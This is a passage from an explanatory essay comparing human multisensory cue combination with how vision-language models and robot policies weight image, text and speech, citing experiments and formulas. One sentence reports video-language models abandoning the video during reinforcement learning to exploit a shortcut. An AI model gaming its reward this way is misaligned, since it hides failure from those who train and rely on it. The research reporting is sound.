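A model can beat the optimal rule because the rule is optimal only among weighted averages of two finished estimates. Llama-4 Maverick received the whole image and the whole text, and could have used one to interpret the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved with both inputs on only two of three tasks.

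### A marker on a ruler

In BayesBench, the picture and the text always describe the same value. Xie and Alanwar made them disagree, and varied the reliability of both. Their picture shows a red marker on a line with tick marks from 0 to 1. Over six levels of visual noise, the marker grows from a small dot to a wide blob and the speckle gets heavier. A sentence also gives a position, either exactly or as a range such as "between 0.4 and 0.6", with six levels of reliability.

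The prompt stated that both sources described the same marker, much as Alais and Burr had asked their observers to imagine a single event. On most trials with both cues, the text value differed from the picture value by 0.05 or 0.10. Each of six open models received 250 pairs for each of the 36 combinations of picture and text quality, or 9,000 pairs per model. A regression then estimated how much the model's answer changed with the value of each cue.

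The ideal weight depends on how one reads the sentence. Read literally, "between 0.4 and 0.6" means that every value in that range is equally likely and every value outside it is impossible. If a sharp picture puts the marker at 0.57, the best answer is then 0.57. If the picture is useless, the best guess is the midpoint, 0.5. An observer who instead treated the range as a Gaussian centred on 0.5 would pull every answer towards the midpoint. Xie and Alanwar calculated the ideal under both readings from each model's errors when it had only the picture or only the sentence.

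They then plotted the measured weight on the picture against the ideal weight across the 36 combinations. A slope of 0.5 means the measured weight rises by only 0.1 when the ideal weight rises by 0.2.

| Model | Slope, range as stated | Slope, range as a bell curve | Slope, range as stated, no instruction to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
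| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Every slope is positive, so all six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable relative to the text. Most slopes are well below 1, and the bell-curve column overstates how well the models did, because the sentences gave plain ranges. The models also didn't need to be told to combine the sources. Leaving out that instruction raised the slope in four of the five models tested without it.

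Model size doesn't obviously explain the differences. The largest model has the highest slope, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL has a higher slope than its newer, slightly larger successor. The two models that read the ruler worst have the lowest slopes. They are also the only two that don't contain a Qwen language model. Because the other four all do, the six models are not six independent cases.

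A good slope doesn't guarantee the right weights, since a model could track reliability and still give the picture too little weight throughout. The average weight on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models, compared with ideal averages of 0.15 to 0.54. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made the position harder to read, five models nearly ignored the picture even though it was still useful. They gave it an average weight between 0.00 and 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. Qwen3-VL-32B gave a sharp picture too much weight, 0.70 even when the sentence stated an exact value.

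### Copying can pass for blending

Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range, which changes how the weights should be interpreted.

Suppose the picture puts the marker at 0.50 and the midpoint of the range is 0.60. A model that blends the two cues, with a weight of 0.3 on the picture, answers 0.57 every time. A second model never combines the cues, but copies the midpoint on seven trials out of ten and reads the picture on the other three. Its average answer is also 0.57, and a regression gives the picture a weight of 0.3 for both models.

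Copying can even produce a sizeable slope. If a model copies the midpoint on 80% of trials when the sentence is precise and on 20% when it is vague, the measured weight on the picture rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The model responds to reliability, but by changing how often it uses each source.

It loses the drop in variance, which is the best evidence that people really average. Xie and Alanwar report weights and copying rates but don't test variance, so their results can't show how much the models really averaged.

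Some of the copying was reasonable. A sixth of the pairs came with an exact sentence, and the midpoint is a sensible answer when the picture is very poor. But these cases don't easily explain a copying rate of 78%, and Xie and Alanwar conclude that a weight of 0.3 often means copying on most trials.

### Adding up log-odds

Many questions can't be answered with an intermediate value like 0.57. If a photograph shows a blue sky and a passage describes a grey one, the model has to name one colour. The probabilities it assigns to each colour can still be a compromise between the image and the text, and Barua and colleagues measured these probabilities.

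They took 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes, and paired each picture with a passage that supported a different answer. Call the text's answer $a_T$ and the picture's answer $a_V$, and let $t$ be the passage and $v$ the picture. The model's preference with both in view is the log-odds

$$s_J = \log \frac{P(a_T \mid t, v)}{P(a_V \mid t, v)}$$

which is positive when the model favours the text's answer. Bayes' rule splits it into evidence and prior:

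$$s_J = \log \frac{P(t, v \mid a_T)}{P(t, v \mid a_V)} + \pi_0$$

The prior, $\pi_0$, is the log-odds between the two answers when the model is given only the question. For example, a model asked only "What colour is the sky?" will probably favour blue.

The next step assumes that, once the answer is fixed, the passage and the picture are independent pieces of evidence. The probability of seeing both is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

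$$s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0$$

The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the text evidence and the image evidence. We can't observe them directly, but the log-odds given only the text, $s_T$, equal $e_T + \pi_0$, so subtracting the prior $\pi_0$ gives $e_T$. The same subtraction gives $e_V$ from the log-odds given only the image. Without it, adding the two single-source log-odds would count the prior twice.

Finally, Barua and colleagues allow the model to give either source too much or too little weight:

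$$s_J = \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V + \pi_0$$

An ideal observer has $\beta_T = \beta_V = 1$. The ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ is the integration bias, a fixed tendency to give one modality more weight than its evidence warrants.

These weights differ from those in the human rule, which add up to one and change with reliability. Here reliability affects the evidence itself. Suppose the two candidate answers are positions $a$ and $b$, with the point $m$ halfway between them, and a cue gives the reading $x$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The evidence for $a$ over $b$ is

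$$e = \frac{(a - b)(x - m)}{\sigma^2}$$

so doubling the variance halves the evidence. Adding the evidence from two cues gives

$$e_1 + e_2 = (a - b)(\hat{s} - m)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the reliability-weighted average of the two readings. The sum favours $a$ exactly when that average lies closer to $a$ than to $b$. With equal weights of 1 and no prior, adding log-odds is thus the human rule applied to a choice between two answers.

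An example shows how evidence and bias can pull in different directions. Let the text evidence be +4, the image evidence −2, and the prior zero. The weights are 0.6 for text and 1.0 for the image, so the model is biased towards the image:

$$s_J = 0.6 \times 4 + 1.0 \times (-2) = +0.4$$

Log-odds of +0.4 give the text's answer a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60. The model favours the text's answer although it weights the image more, because the text evidence is twice as strong. If blur then cuts the image evidence to −1, the log-odds rise to +1.4 and the probability to 0.80, with no change in the weights.

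### Predicting combinations the formula had not met

To test the formula, Barua and colleagues blurred each picture to six levels, from none to very heavy, and replaced 0 to 100% of the words in each passage with random ones, also in six steps. This gave 36 conditions per question. They fitted the two weights using only the 11 conditions where at least one source was intact. They then used these weights to predict the results in the other 25, where both were damaged, on questions they had not used for fitting.

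$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measured log-odds that a rule predicts. The table gives it for four models, averaged over the three kinds of picture.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident modality | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
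| Fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The first rule is winner-take-all, in which the model uses whichever source gives the stronger preference on its own and ignores the other. This rule would also make preferences shift as a source got worse, so the shift alone could not rule it out. It predicted preferences much less accurately than the formula with fitted weights, and Barua and colleagues reject it.

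The gap somewhat exaggerates the case for adding the evidence, because the winning formula had two adjustable numbers and the winner-take-all rule had none. It is fairer to compare the winner-take-all rule with the second row, which also has no adjustable numbers. In that comparison, adding the evidence wins only narrowly in three of the four models. A random forest, a flexible statistical method, provides better support. It could have learned to switch between sources if switching had predicted the data, but given the same measurements, it improved on the formula by at most 0.015.

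The interaction in the last row, which would let the effect of the passage depend on how strongly the picture favours an answer, added almost nothing. Although attention can mix image and text in many ways, the residual stream is a running sum, and a model computes its final scores from that sum by a nearly linear step. Contributions that don't interfere with one another along the way would therefore add in log-odds. The additive rule might come from this architecture as much as from anything resembling perception, though nobody has tested that.

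The weights also carried over to kinds of damage not used to fit them. Barua and colleagues blacked out scattered pixels instead of blurring the picture, and had a language model rewrite each passage so that it stayed fluent but gave less and less support. For example, a sentence that named a skier's brand of skis became one about partial lettering, and eventually one that mentioned no brand. The original weights predicted the new preferences almost as well as newly fitted weights did, with $R^2$ values within 0.021 of each other. The ratio of text weight to image weight changed by less than 10% in every model, including three larger ones.

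The weights did not change under a new kind of damage, which is good evidence that they depend on the model and the type of question rather than on the particular use of blur and scrambled words.

It also helps explain why reports conflict about which modality models prefer. On undamaged inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence in all four models, because the answer is stated in the passage but has to be inferred from the picture. For Qwen3.5-4B on questions about real-world scenes, the evidence averaged 4.8 for text and −1.7 for images. The model gave the image more weight (0.71, against 0.48 for text), yet the text still contributed about 2.3 and the image only −1.2. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a model's preference depends on how uncertain it is about each modality, as well as on a bias.

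The models differed in whether they favoured the image or the text. The same two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave the image more weight on all three kinds of picture. Gemma3-4B was close to balanced or leaned slightly towards the text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B mostly favoured the text.

### How much of the human rule carries over?

Alais and Burr predicted people's combined judgements from single-sense trials alone, without fitting any weights. The equivalent method for models, in the second row of the table, predicts 48% to 72% of the variation. The values of 69% to 86% require fitting the weights to answers the models gave when they had both sources. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of what a given model's weights should be.

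In almost all the departures, each source moves the model less when the other is present than it does alone. In fits to individual questions, every weight was below 1, ranging from about 0.43 to 0.93. The weights were also all below 1 for the three larger models.

Part of this shortfall may be an artefact. Noise in a predictor flattens the slope of a regression, so noisy measurements of evidence would make the weights look too small. When Barua and colleagues averaged over questions first, many weights rose to around 1, and a few exceeded it. But averaging did not remove the shortfall in the text weights of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which stayed between 0.55 and 0.74.

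Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested essentially the same formula on four open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using photographs and false captions or similar sentences. To correct the weights for the noise, they asked every question twice, swapping the order of the two answer options, and used the disagreement between the two runs. The corrected image weights were still only 0.59 to 0.90, and the text weights 0.61 to 0.78. The correction can remove only noise that depends on the order of the options, but the shortfall now looks real in at least some models.

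Weights below 1 may be appropriate, because a model that is overconfident when given a single source should weight that source less than its log-odds imply. The formula measures evidence by the model's confidence, whereas the experiments with people measured how much their judgements varied. A clear but false caption counts as strong evidence by the formula's measure, so a model could follow the formula perfectly and still be badly wrong.

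The parallel between people and models is therefore real but loose, if the standard is that both follow the same rule. In both, degrading a cue lowers its influence, and a preference can shift gradually from one source to the other. But people come much closer to the predicted weights in the best experiments, and they show the drop in variance that real averaging produces. Evidence of this drop is mostly missing for models. It can't appear in a choice between two words, and among the studies that asked for numbers, only BayesBench compared errors with one input and with two.

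The mistakes that people and models make don't match well either, and matching mistakes would be better evidence of a similarity than matching successes. Battaglia and colleagues found that people gave vision too much weight, whereas some models give too much weight to images and others to text.

The ruler results, which show copying, could be consistent with the log-odds results, which show blending. A model may combine the two sources in its probabilities and then output only the most probable answer. It would then answer "0.60" on many trials even though the picture had some influence on the probabilities. Measuring the probabilities of different numbers in the ruler task would show whether this happens.

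### Other tasks and newer models

The weights a model gives to image and text can vary with the task. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, degraded either the picture or the text and measured how far six open models shifted towards the intact source. When a chart conflicted with a written report, all six shifted further if the chart was degraded. When two arithmetic problems conflicted, one typed and the other shown as a picture of text, five of the six shifted further if the typed text was degraded.

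The reversal remained after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered the model's accuracy when it had only the damaged source. Without this adjustment, unequal damage could explain the reversal, since a given level of blur might destroy more information than a given number of wrong letters. The reversal also remained when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables.

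A reliability rule applies to the chart and the report because they answer the same question. The two arithmetic problems have no common quantity to estimate, so the model has to choose which one to solve. It's not clear that reliability-weighted combination would be the right response in that task, which matters when comparing the model with people.

Most of the fitted weights come from small models. Of the four models that Barua and colleagues studied in most detail, three have 3 or 4 billion parameters. Their replications on larger models went up to 12 billion parameters and gave similar fits, with $R^2$ between 0.76 and 0.87. The largest model in the ruler experiment had 32 billion parameters. BayesBench included leading commercial models, but newer generations have replaced them.

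The most recent study, *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. All three relied less on the picture as blur or noise degraded it. The direction of the effect therefore extends to models near the current frontier. But the picture conflicted with the model's own expectation, not with supplied text, so the result is weak evidence of how these models weight a caption.

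Vankadaru and DuTell also fitted an additive formula to eleven open models. Image clarity and the strength of the expectation both mattered in ten of them, with no sign of an interaction, yet together they accounted for only 3 to 10% of the variation in individual decisions. One likely reason for the contrast with Barua and colleagues is that they used the nominal level of blur, which is the same for every picture. The same blur can wipe out a small object and leave a large one recognisable. Barua and colleagues measured the evidence that remained in each picture for each model. (The two figures also measure different things, a yes-or-no outcome in one case and a graded preference in the other.)

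Some models shrink every picture before processing it, which removes most of the blur. In their results for three models, blurring the full-size picture had almost no effect on the decision, but applying the same blur after shrinking had a clear effect. An experimenter who missed this could wrongly conclude that a model ignores reliability, when little of the blur had reached it.

Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern on charts in two other commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, which shifted further when the chart was the damaged source. Basavaraj and Chandel tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 questions. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 60.2% when a document contradicted the picture, and about a third of its answers followed the false text.

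None of this gives weights for image and supplied text, because the researchers could not get the probabilities they needed from these commercial models. The ruler experiment avoids that problem because the model only has to reply with a number. Running it on a frontier model, with each cue alone and then with both, would give the weights and the missing test of variance.

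## Why does one sense or modality dominate?

A cue's weight usually falls gradually as the cue becomes less reliable. Sometimes, though, one cue determines the answer and the other seems to have no effect, which psychologists call sensory dominance. The corresponding term for models, modality preference, means only that a model tends to give one modality's answer when two disagree, whatever the cause. Poor reliability explains some of these cases, but in others the overridden cue was reliable.

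### Sight over touch, hearing over sight

The best-known case of sight overruling touch is a 1964 experiment by Irvin Rock and Jack Victor. People held a square while looking at it through a lens that halved its apparent width. A cloth hid the hand holding the square, so they didn't see their fingers shrink too. They then drew the square or chose a match for it, and most never noticed that what they saw differed from what they felt.

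The ranking of the senses can change when vision gets worse. Barua and colleagues cite work from 1983 in which Morton Heller blurred people's vision, and touch became the dominant sense for shape.

Hearing dominates vision in the sound-induced flash illusion. When people see one brief flash while hearing two beeps, many report two flashes. Keil (2020) calls this the fission illusion in *Double Flash Illusions*. In the fusion illusion, one beep makes two flashes look like one. Participants in *Grey matter volume in early human visual cortex predicts proneness* experienced the fission illusion on 62% of trials on average, with individual rates ranging from 2% to 100%.

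Even here, sound only partly determines how many flashes people report. In *The Impact of Spatial Incongruence on an Auditory-Visual Illusion*, a second beep raised the number of reported flashes from about one to about two. With three or four beeps, the number stayed near two, even though the same people could count three silent flashes fairly easily. The experiment found no fusion illusion.

In 1980 Robert Welch and David Warren proposed that the sense better suited to a task dominates in such cases, which means vision for space and hearing for time. They called this rule modality appropriateness. Reliability weighting explains most of the pattern. Vision usually locates things more precisely, and hearing usually separates moments more finely, so each should get more weight in those judgments. Reliability weighting also predicts when the usually dominant sense will stop dominating, as vision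 did when Alais and Burr blurred their lights. Modality appropriateness is then a summary of which sense is normally more reliable, but it leaves out the extra weight on vision that Battaglia and colleagues found.

Modality appropriateness also leaves out tasks that require judging neither place nor time. *Listen to Your Heart* gives the example of noticing that something has changed, for which modality appropriateness makes no strong prediction. Reporting which stimuli are present is another such task, and it produces one of the most thoroughly studied cases of visual dominance.

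### The Colavita effect

*The Colavita Visual Dominance Effect* (2012) reviews the experiments that followed Frank Colavita's 1974 original. People press one key when they hear a sound, another when they see a light, and both keys when the two come together. Often 40% of trials contain only a sound, 40% only a light and 20% both, and every stimulus is easy to detect. People respond quickly and accurately to either stimulus alone, but when both come together, they often press only the key for the light.

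*Stimulus Onset Modulates Auditory and Visual Dominance* reports that 98% of responses to the audiovisual pairs in Colavita's first experiment were "visual only". That figure overstates the effect, because each participant in his early studies was given at most five or six pairs, and he told participants in the first experiment that the pairs were accidents.

Modern versions produce smaller effects. In *Semantic congruence impacts audiovisual processing in the Colavita effect* (Dyck, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), 67 students saw pictures or written names of animals and heard animal sounds or spoken names. On trials with both a visual and an auditory stimulus, they answered "visual only" 6% of the time and "auditory only" 2% of the time.

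Reliability weighting explains little of this effect, because the light and the sound don't disagree and there is no single quantity to estimate from both. The effect persists when people rate the two as equally intense, and even when they rate the sound as twice as intense. Faster responses to light don't explain it either. Egeth and Sager found that people responded sooner to a sound alone than to a light alone, but sooner to the light when both came together.

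The 2012 review goes through other explanations and finds each one wanting:

- **Attention.** Telling people to attend to sounds, or making sounds more common, can shrink or abolish the effect but doesn't reverse it.
- **Two key presses.** The effect remains when people have a single third key for "both".
- **Earlier awareness of the light.** When the light and sound began together, people gave 10.3% "visual only" and 2.4% "auditory only" responses. Delaying the light by 50 ms changed these to 4.6% and 2.9%, no longer a significant difference. But when asked which came first, people tended, if anything, to put the sound slightly ahead.

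The evidence on awareness isn't decisive, because every trial in the test of order contained both stimuli, and the Colavita effect depends on how common such pairs are. It persists when they make up 60% of trials or fewer but disappears when they make up 90%. Expectation therefore matters, because someone who expects a single stimulus may stop checking for another after detecting one. This would explain why people miss one of the stimuli, but not why they usually miss the sound.

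In experiments near the threshold of detection, a light slightly lowered people's sensitivity to a sound, but a sound did not lower their sensitivity to a light. People also became more willing to report each stimulus when the two came together, especially the light. According to the review, the loss of sensitivity is too small to explain the usual dominance of vision. It proposes that the two stimuli compete and that the competition favours vision, but this does not explain why vision is favoured.

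Meaning also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. Earlier experiments with up to forty animal pictures and sounds found no difference between matching and mismatched pairs. Dyck and colleagues suspected that people hadn't recognised some of the brief sounds, so they added spoken names. In their second experiment, people wrongly answered "visual only" on 13% of matching pairs and "auditory only" on 5%, compared with 10% and 3% of mismatched pairs. The gap between the two errors was slightly larger for matching pairs, perhaps because people more easily perceive a matching sound and picture as one event.

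Their third experiment complicates that explanation. They expected pairs from different categories, such as a cat with a drum sound, to produce an even smaller gap than pairs from the same category, such as a cat with a dog's bark. Instead, the same-category pairs produced the smaller gap, with 4% "visual only" and 3% "auditory only" errors, compared with 3% and 1% for the different-category pairs.

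### Text, pictures and voices in models

The best-known claim about dominance in models is that text dominates. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reported that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text". The study tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical problems and web pages. Each question came with a text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one, or was irrelevant. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

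They counted only the questions on which a model gave different answers to the picture alone and the text alone. If $p_{txt}$ is the share of these on which it kept the text's answer when it had both, and $p_{img}$ the share on which it kept the picture's, the text preference ratio is

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{p_{txt}}{p_{txt} + p_{img}}$$

The table gives this ratio when the text was false.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
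|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 68% | 83% | 68% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |

"Blind faith" describes the top row much better than the bottom one. Most of the models shown followed false text most often on mathematical problems, where reading the picture is hard. Deng and colleagues also found that models favoured the text when they were confident about it and unsure of the picture, and favoured the picture in the opposite case, so this kind of trust in text isn't blind.

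Factors less related to the quality of the evidence also affected which modality dominated. In Phi-3.5, placing the text before the image increased the preference for text. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference only slightly, from 16.8% to 14.2%.

A year later, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, reported a preference for vision in a study of ten omni-modal models, which take in sound as well as images and text. Each of the 1,000 trials combined a picture, a sound and a short sentence, each from a different category, such as animals, vehicles or musical instruments. The models chose which of three options best described what the example was "mainly about".

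Eight of the ten models chose the answer matching the picture on more than half of trials, with Gemini 3 Flash highest at 82%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the answer matching the sentence on 52% of trials. Every model chose the answer matching the sound on fewer than 21% of trials, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 did so on 1%.

With just a picture and a sentence, however, all ten models favoured the picture, including the two that favoured the sentence when a sound was present. A fixed ranking of modalities can't produce this reversal, because adding a sound wouldn't change whether the picture ranked above the sentence. Similarly, the Colavita review describes an experiment in which people's vision dominated when paired with either hearing or touch, but no sense clearly dominated when all three came together. Nobody has a good explanation for the human result, and only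 two of the ten models changed their preference, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The two studies used different models, pictures and questions, so we can't conclude from them that training on more modalities stopped models from relying too heavily on text. Deng and colleagues asked questions that the picture answered correctly and the false text didn't, while Yan and colleagues asked what a deliberately incoherent example was about, which has no right answer. A fair comparison would test both sets of models on the same items.

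Models show a different kind of text preference with speech, favoring the words over the sound of the voice. Xie and Alanwar describe VoxParadox, a benchmark of 2,000 synthetic clips in which the two conflict. For example, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult", and the question is about the speaker's age. Twelve models answered according to the voice on only 6% to 31% of questions. They answered according to the words 64% of the time.

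### Three causes of the same answer

A model can follow the text because the text evidence is stronger, because it has an integration bias towards text, or because its prior already favoured the text's answer. All three can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a caption describes a car as red, but the picture shows a blue car. Positive numbers favour "red", and each total is the weighted evidence plus the prior.

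| Cause | Text evidence | Image evidence | Text weight | Image weight | Prior for "red" | Total log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger text evidence | +3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bias against the image | +2 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Prior for red cars | +2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |

Swapping the colours identifies the model with a prior for red cars. If the caption now reads "blue" and the picture shows a red car, that model switches to the picture's answer, while the other two still follow the caption. Testing those two on each source alone then shows whether each follows the caption because it provides stronger evidence or because the model is biased towards captions.

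Most preference rates can't distinguish these causes, because they count only answers to conflicting inputs. Barua and colleagues' fitted weights suggest that much of the apparent bias toward text comes from stronger evidence in the text.

Xie and Alanwar measured the influence of a prior using photographs in which they had recoloured familiar things, such as a purple banana. They asked six models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" The picture was the same, so any difference came from the word "banana". Naming the object lowered the probability of reporting the colour in the picture by 0.04 to 0.09, but had no such effect for things without a typical colour, such as cups. The models still reported the unusual colour on 64% to 79% of undamaged images, so the prior had only a minor influence when the picture was clear. In five of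 the six models, its relative influence grew as the colour faded, as it would in a Bayesian observer.

Models seem to underuse the voice for two reasons. Encoders trained for speech recognition suppress pitch, volume and speaker identity in their deeper layers, which weakens the evidence before it reaches the language model. But the language model's answer follows the words even when a probe can recover some of that information from the model's own layers, so weak evidence can't fully explain the problem.

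The Colavita effect can be broken down in the same way. Because the light and sound are matched in intensity, stronger evidence for the light is an unlikely cause. Pairs are also rare, which acts as a prior against reporting both. What remains looks like a bias towards vision. That bias still needs explaining, and a natural place to look is in what brains and models have learned.

### Early experience in cats and children

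Neurons in the superior colliculus have to learn to combine the senses. In 2004, Mark Wallace, Barry Stein and colleagues reported that many collicular neurons in cats raised in darkness responded to both lights and sounds, but a light and a sound together produced no more spikes than the more effective of the two alone. Receiving input from both senses is therefore not enough to make a neuron respond more strongly to the combination.

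The animal's experience shapes how these neurons combine sights and sounds. Wallace and Stein later raised cats in darkness interrupted only by flashes paired with simultaneous bursts of noise from a different place. Some neurons then showed enhancement for lights and sounds that were apart in space, contrary to the usual spatial rule.

*The normal environment delays the development of multisensory integration* reports that cats raised in constant masking noise quickly acquired multisensory enhancement once experimenters repeatedly exposed them to a single pairing of light and sound. Ordinary housing didn't have this effect despite its much richer mix of sights and sounds, probably because any particular sight and sound occur together less regularly there.

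Until about age eight, children let one sense dominate even when it is the less precise one. In 2008 Monica Gori and colleagues asked children aged five to ten to compare the heights of blocks that they could see from the front and feel from behind. As in the experiments with adults, the seen and felt heights sometimes differed slightly. Children under eight relied on touch, although they judged height more precisely by sight. When they judged the tilt of a bar, sight dominated instead. Children began to weight each sense roughly by its reliability only between ages eight and ten.

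Gori and colleagues suggest that young children use one sense to calibrate the other. A block's image on the retina shrinks with distance, but the gap between the finger and thumb gripping it doesn't, so touch is a better reference for size even if its individual readings are noisier. Averaging the two estimates would hide the discrepancy the child needs to learn from.

Marko Nardini and colleagues found a similar delay in navigation in the same year. Adults were more precise when they could use both landmarks and a sense of their own movement. Children up to eight were not, and their answers were consistent with relying on one cue on some trials and the other on the rest. This resembles the copying in the ruler experiment with VLMs.

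The visual advantage in simple detection also seems to develop with age. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that adults show it but children don't. Experience or brain maturation could explain the change, and comparing age groups can't separate their effects.

### Competition during training

Networks trained on two modalities often end up using mainly one. In 2022 Yu Huang and colleagues explained this "modality competition" mathematically, using a simple classifier with a separate encoder for each modality, whose outputs are combined at the end. In this model, the encoders compete during training and only some of them learn useful features, so the joint network can do worse than the best network trained on one modality. Training adjusts the weights in response to errors, so once the network can avoid most errors using one modality, the other encoder has little left to learn from.

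In 2024 Yedi Zhang, Peter Latham and Andrew Saxe worked out how long a network spends using just one modality. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, so the mathematics stays manageable. The simplest version has one number for each input and two layers of weights on each side:

$$\hat{y} = w_A x_A + w_B x_B$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are each the product of the two weights on that side. Both start near zero. A product of small weights grows exponentially at first, at a rate proportional to the covariance between its input and the right answer. Call these covariances $c_A$ and $c_B$, and let $c_A$ be larger. Modality A then takes off first, at time $t_A$. After that, B can learn only from the errors that A leaves, and its covariance with those errors is

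$$r_B = c_B - \frac{c_A\,c_{AB}}{v_A}$$

where $c_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two inputs and $v_A$ is the variance of A. When A takes off, B still lacks growth of $(c_A - c_B)\,t_A$ on a logarithmic scale, and it makes this up at the new rate. Modality B therefore takes off at

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{c_A - c_B}{|r_B|}$$

Suppose both inputs have a variance of 1, with $c_A = 0.8$ and $c_B = 0.6$.

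| Covariance between the inputs | What B can still learn, $r_B$ | Time until B takes off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.33 times as long as A |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | twice as long as A |
| 0.75 | 0 | never |

B alone would predict the answer equally well in every row. In the last row, B adds nothing to what A already provides, so the network never learns to use it.

Dominance also depends on where in the network the inputs join. If they join in the first layer of a linear network, the network learns from both at the same time. If they join later, the network goes through a phase of learning from only one modality, and in deeper networks this phase lasts longer the later they join. When the network has more parameters than the data can determine, a long phase can leave a permanent bias toward that modality, because the network may fit the remaining errors without learning to use the other one properly.

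The modality a network learns first isn't necessarily the more informative one. Doubling every value of $x_A$ adds no information and doesn't change its reliability as a cue, but it doubles the covariance between $x_A$ and the answer, so the network learns to use $x_A$ faster. A network can therefore favour a modality just because its numbers are larger.

Early training can also have a lasting effect on how well a network combines its inputs. Michael Kleinman, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto (2023) disrupted one of two input sources, or broke the correspondence between them, early in training. The networks remained worse at combining the sources even after long training on normal data. Among linear networks, only deep ones showed this critical period. Training a network to reconstruct one source from the other made it much more resistant to the disruption. The outcome resembles that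 of the cats raised in the dark, but it arose because early training led the networks to a solution that later training didn't undo, not because a biologically timed period of learning had ended.

These are results about small networks that learn from nothing. Most VLMs start with a language model that has already trained on enormous amounts of text, so the text side has a head start before the first picture arrives. Deng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why this might produce a preference for text. With $N$ text-only examples and $M$ multimodal ones, their upper limit on the expected error for multimodal data includes the term

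$$\frac{N}{N + M}\,\varepsilon_{cross}$$

where $\varepsilon_{cross}$ measures how much the two kinds of data interfere with each other. The limit for text-only data has $M$ on top instead. If text outnumbers multimodal data nine to one, the factors are 0.9 and 0.1. A higher limit doesn't have to mean more errors, though, and neither limit determines which source wins when the two disagree.

Their own fine-tuning results suggest that the content of the examples matters at least as much as the quantity. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on just 1,000 more examples, about 200 of which paired a picture with a false text. Its accuracy on photographs with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, while its accuracy with helpful text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. A thousand examples barely change the ratio of text to pictures in the model's whole training. They may simply have taught it that a text beside a picture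 can be wrong. (Fine-tuning comes last, so its examples also count for more than their number suggests.)

Xie and Alanwar cite a 2026 study in which video-language models stopped using the video during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. A penalty prevented this only if it was applied before the shortcut had formed.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

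Robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements, show the opposite preference from many question-answering models: they tend to neglect language. Xie and Alanwar tested whether this depends on how much the instruction adds to the picture. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction, on simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO. Three of its task sets differ in the way they needed:

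- In the Goal set, one scene allows ten tasks, so only the instruction identifies the task.
- In the Object set, each target object comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout gives the task away.
- In the Spatial set, all ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where things start, so the instruction is redundant.

The researchers ran 21,350 episodes in which they kept the starting scene fixed and either swapped in the instruction for another task possible in that scene or made the instruction progressively less readable. They then repeated the tests with a second policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, for 5,400 episodes. They could not swap instructions in the Spatial set because its tasks share a goal.

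| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: completes the swapped-in task | 97% | 97% |
| Goal: completes it when the instruction is unreadable | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Object: completes the swapped-in task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object: succeeds when the instruction is unreadable | 97–100% | 62–72% |
| Spatial: succeeds when the instruction is unreadable | 61–64% | 76–79% |

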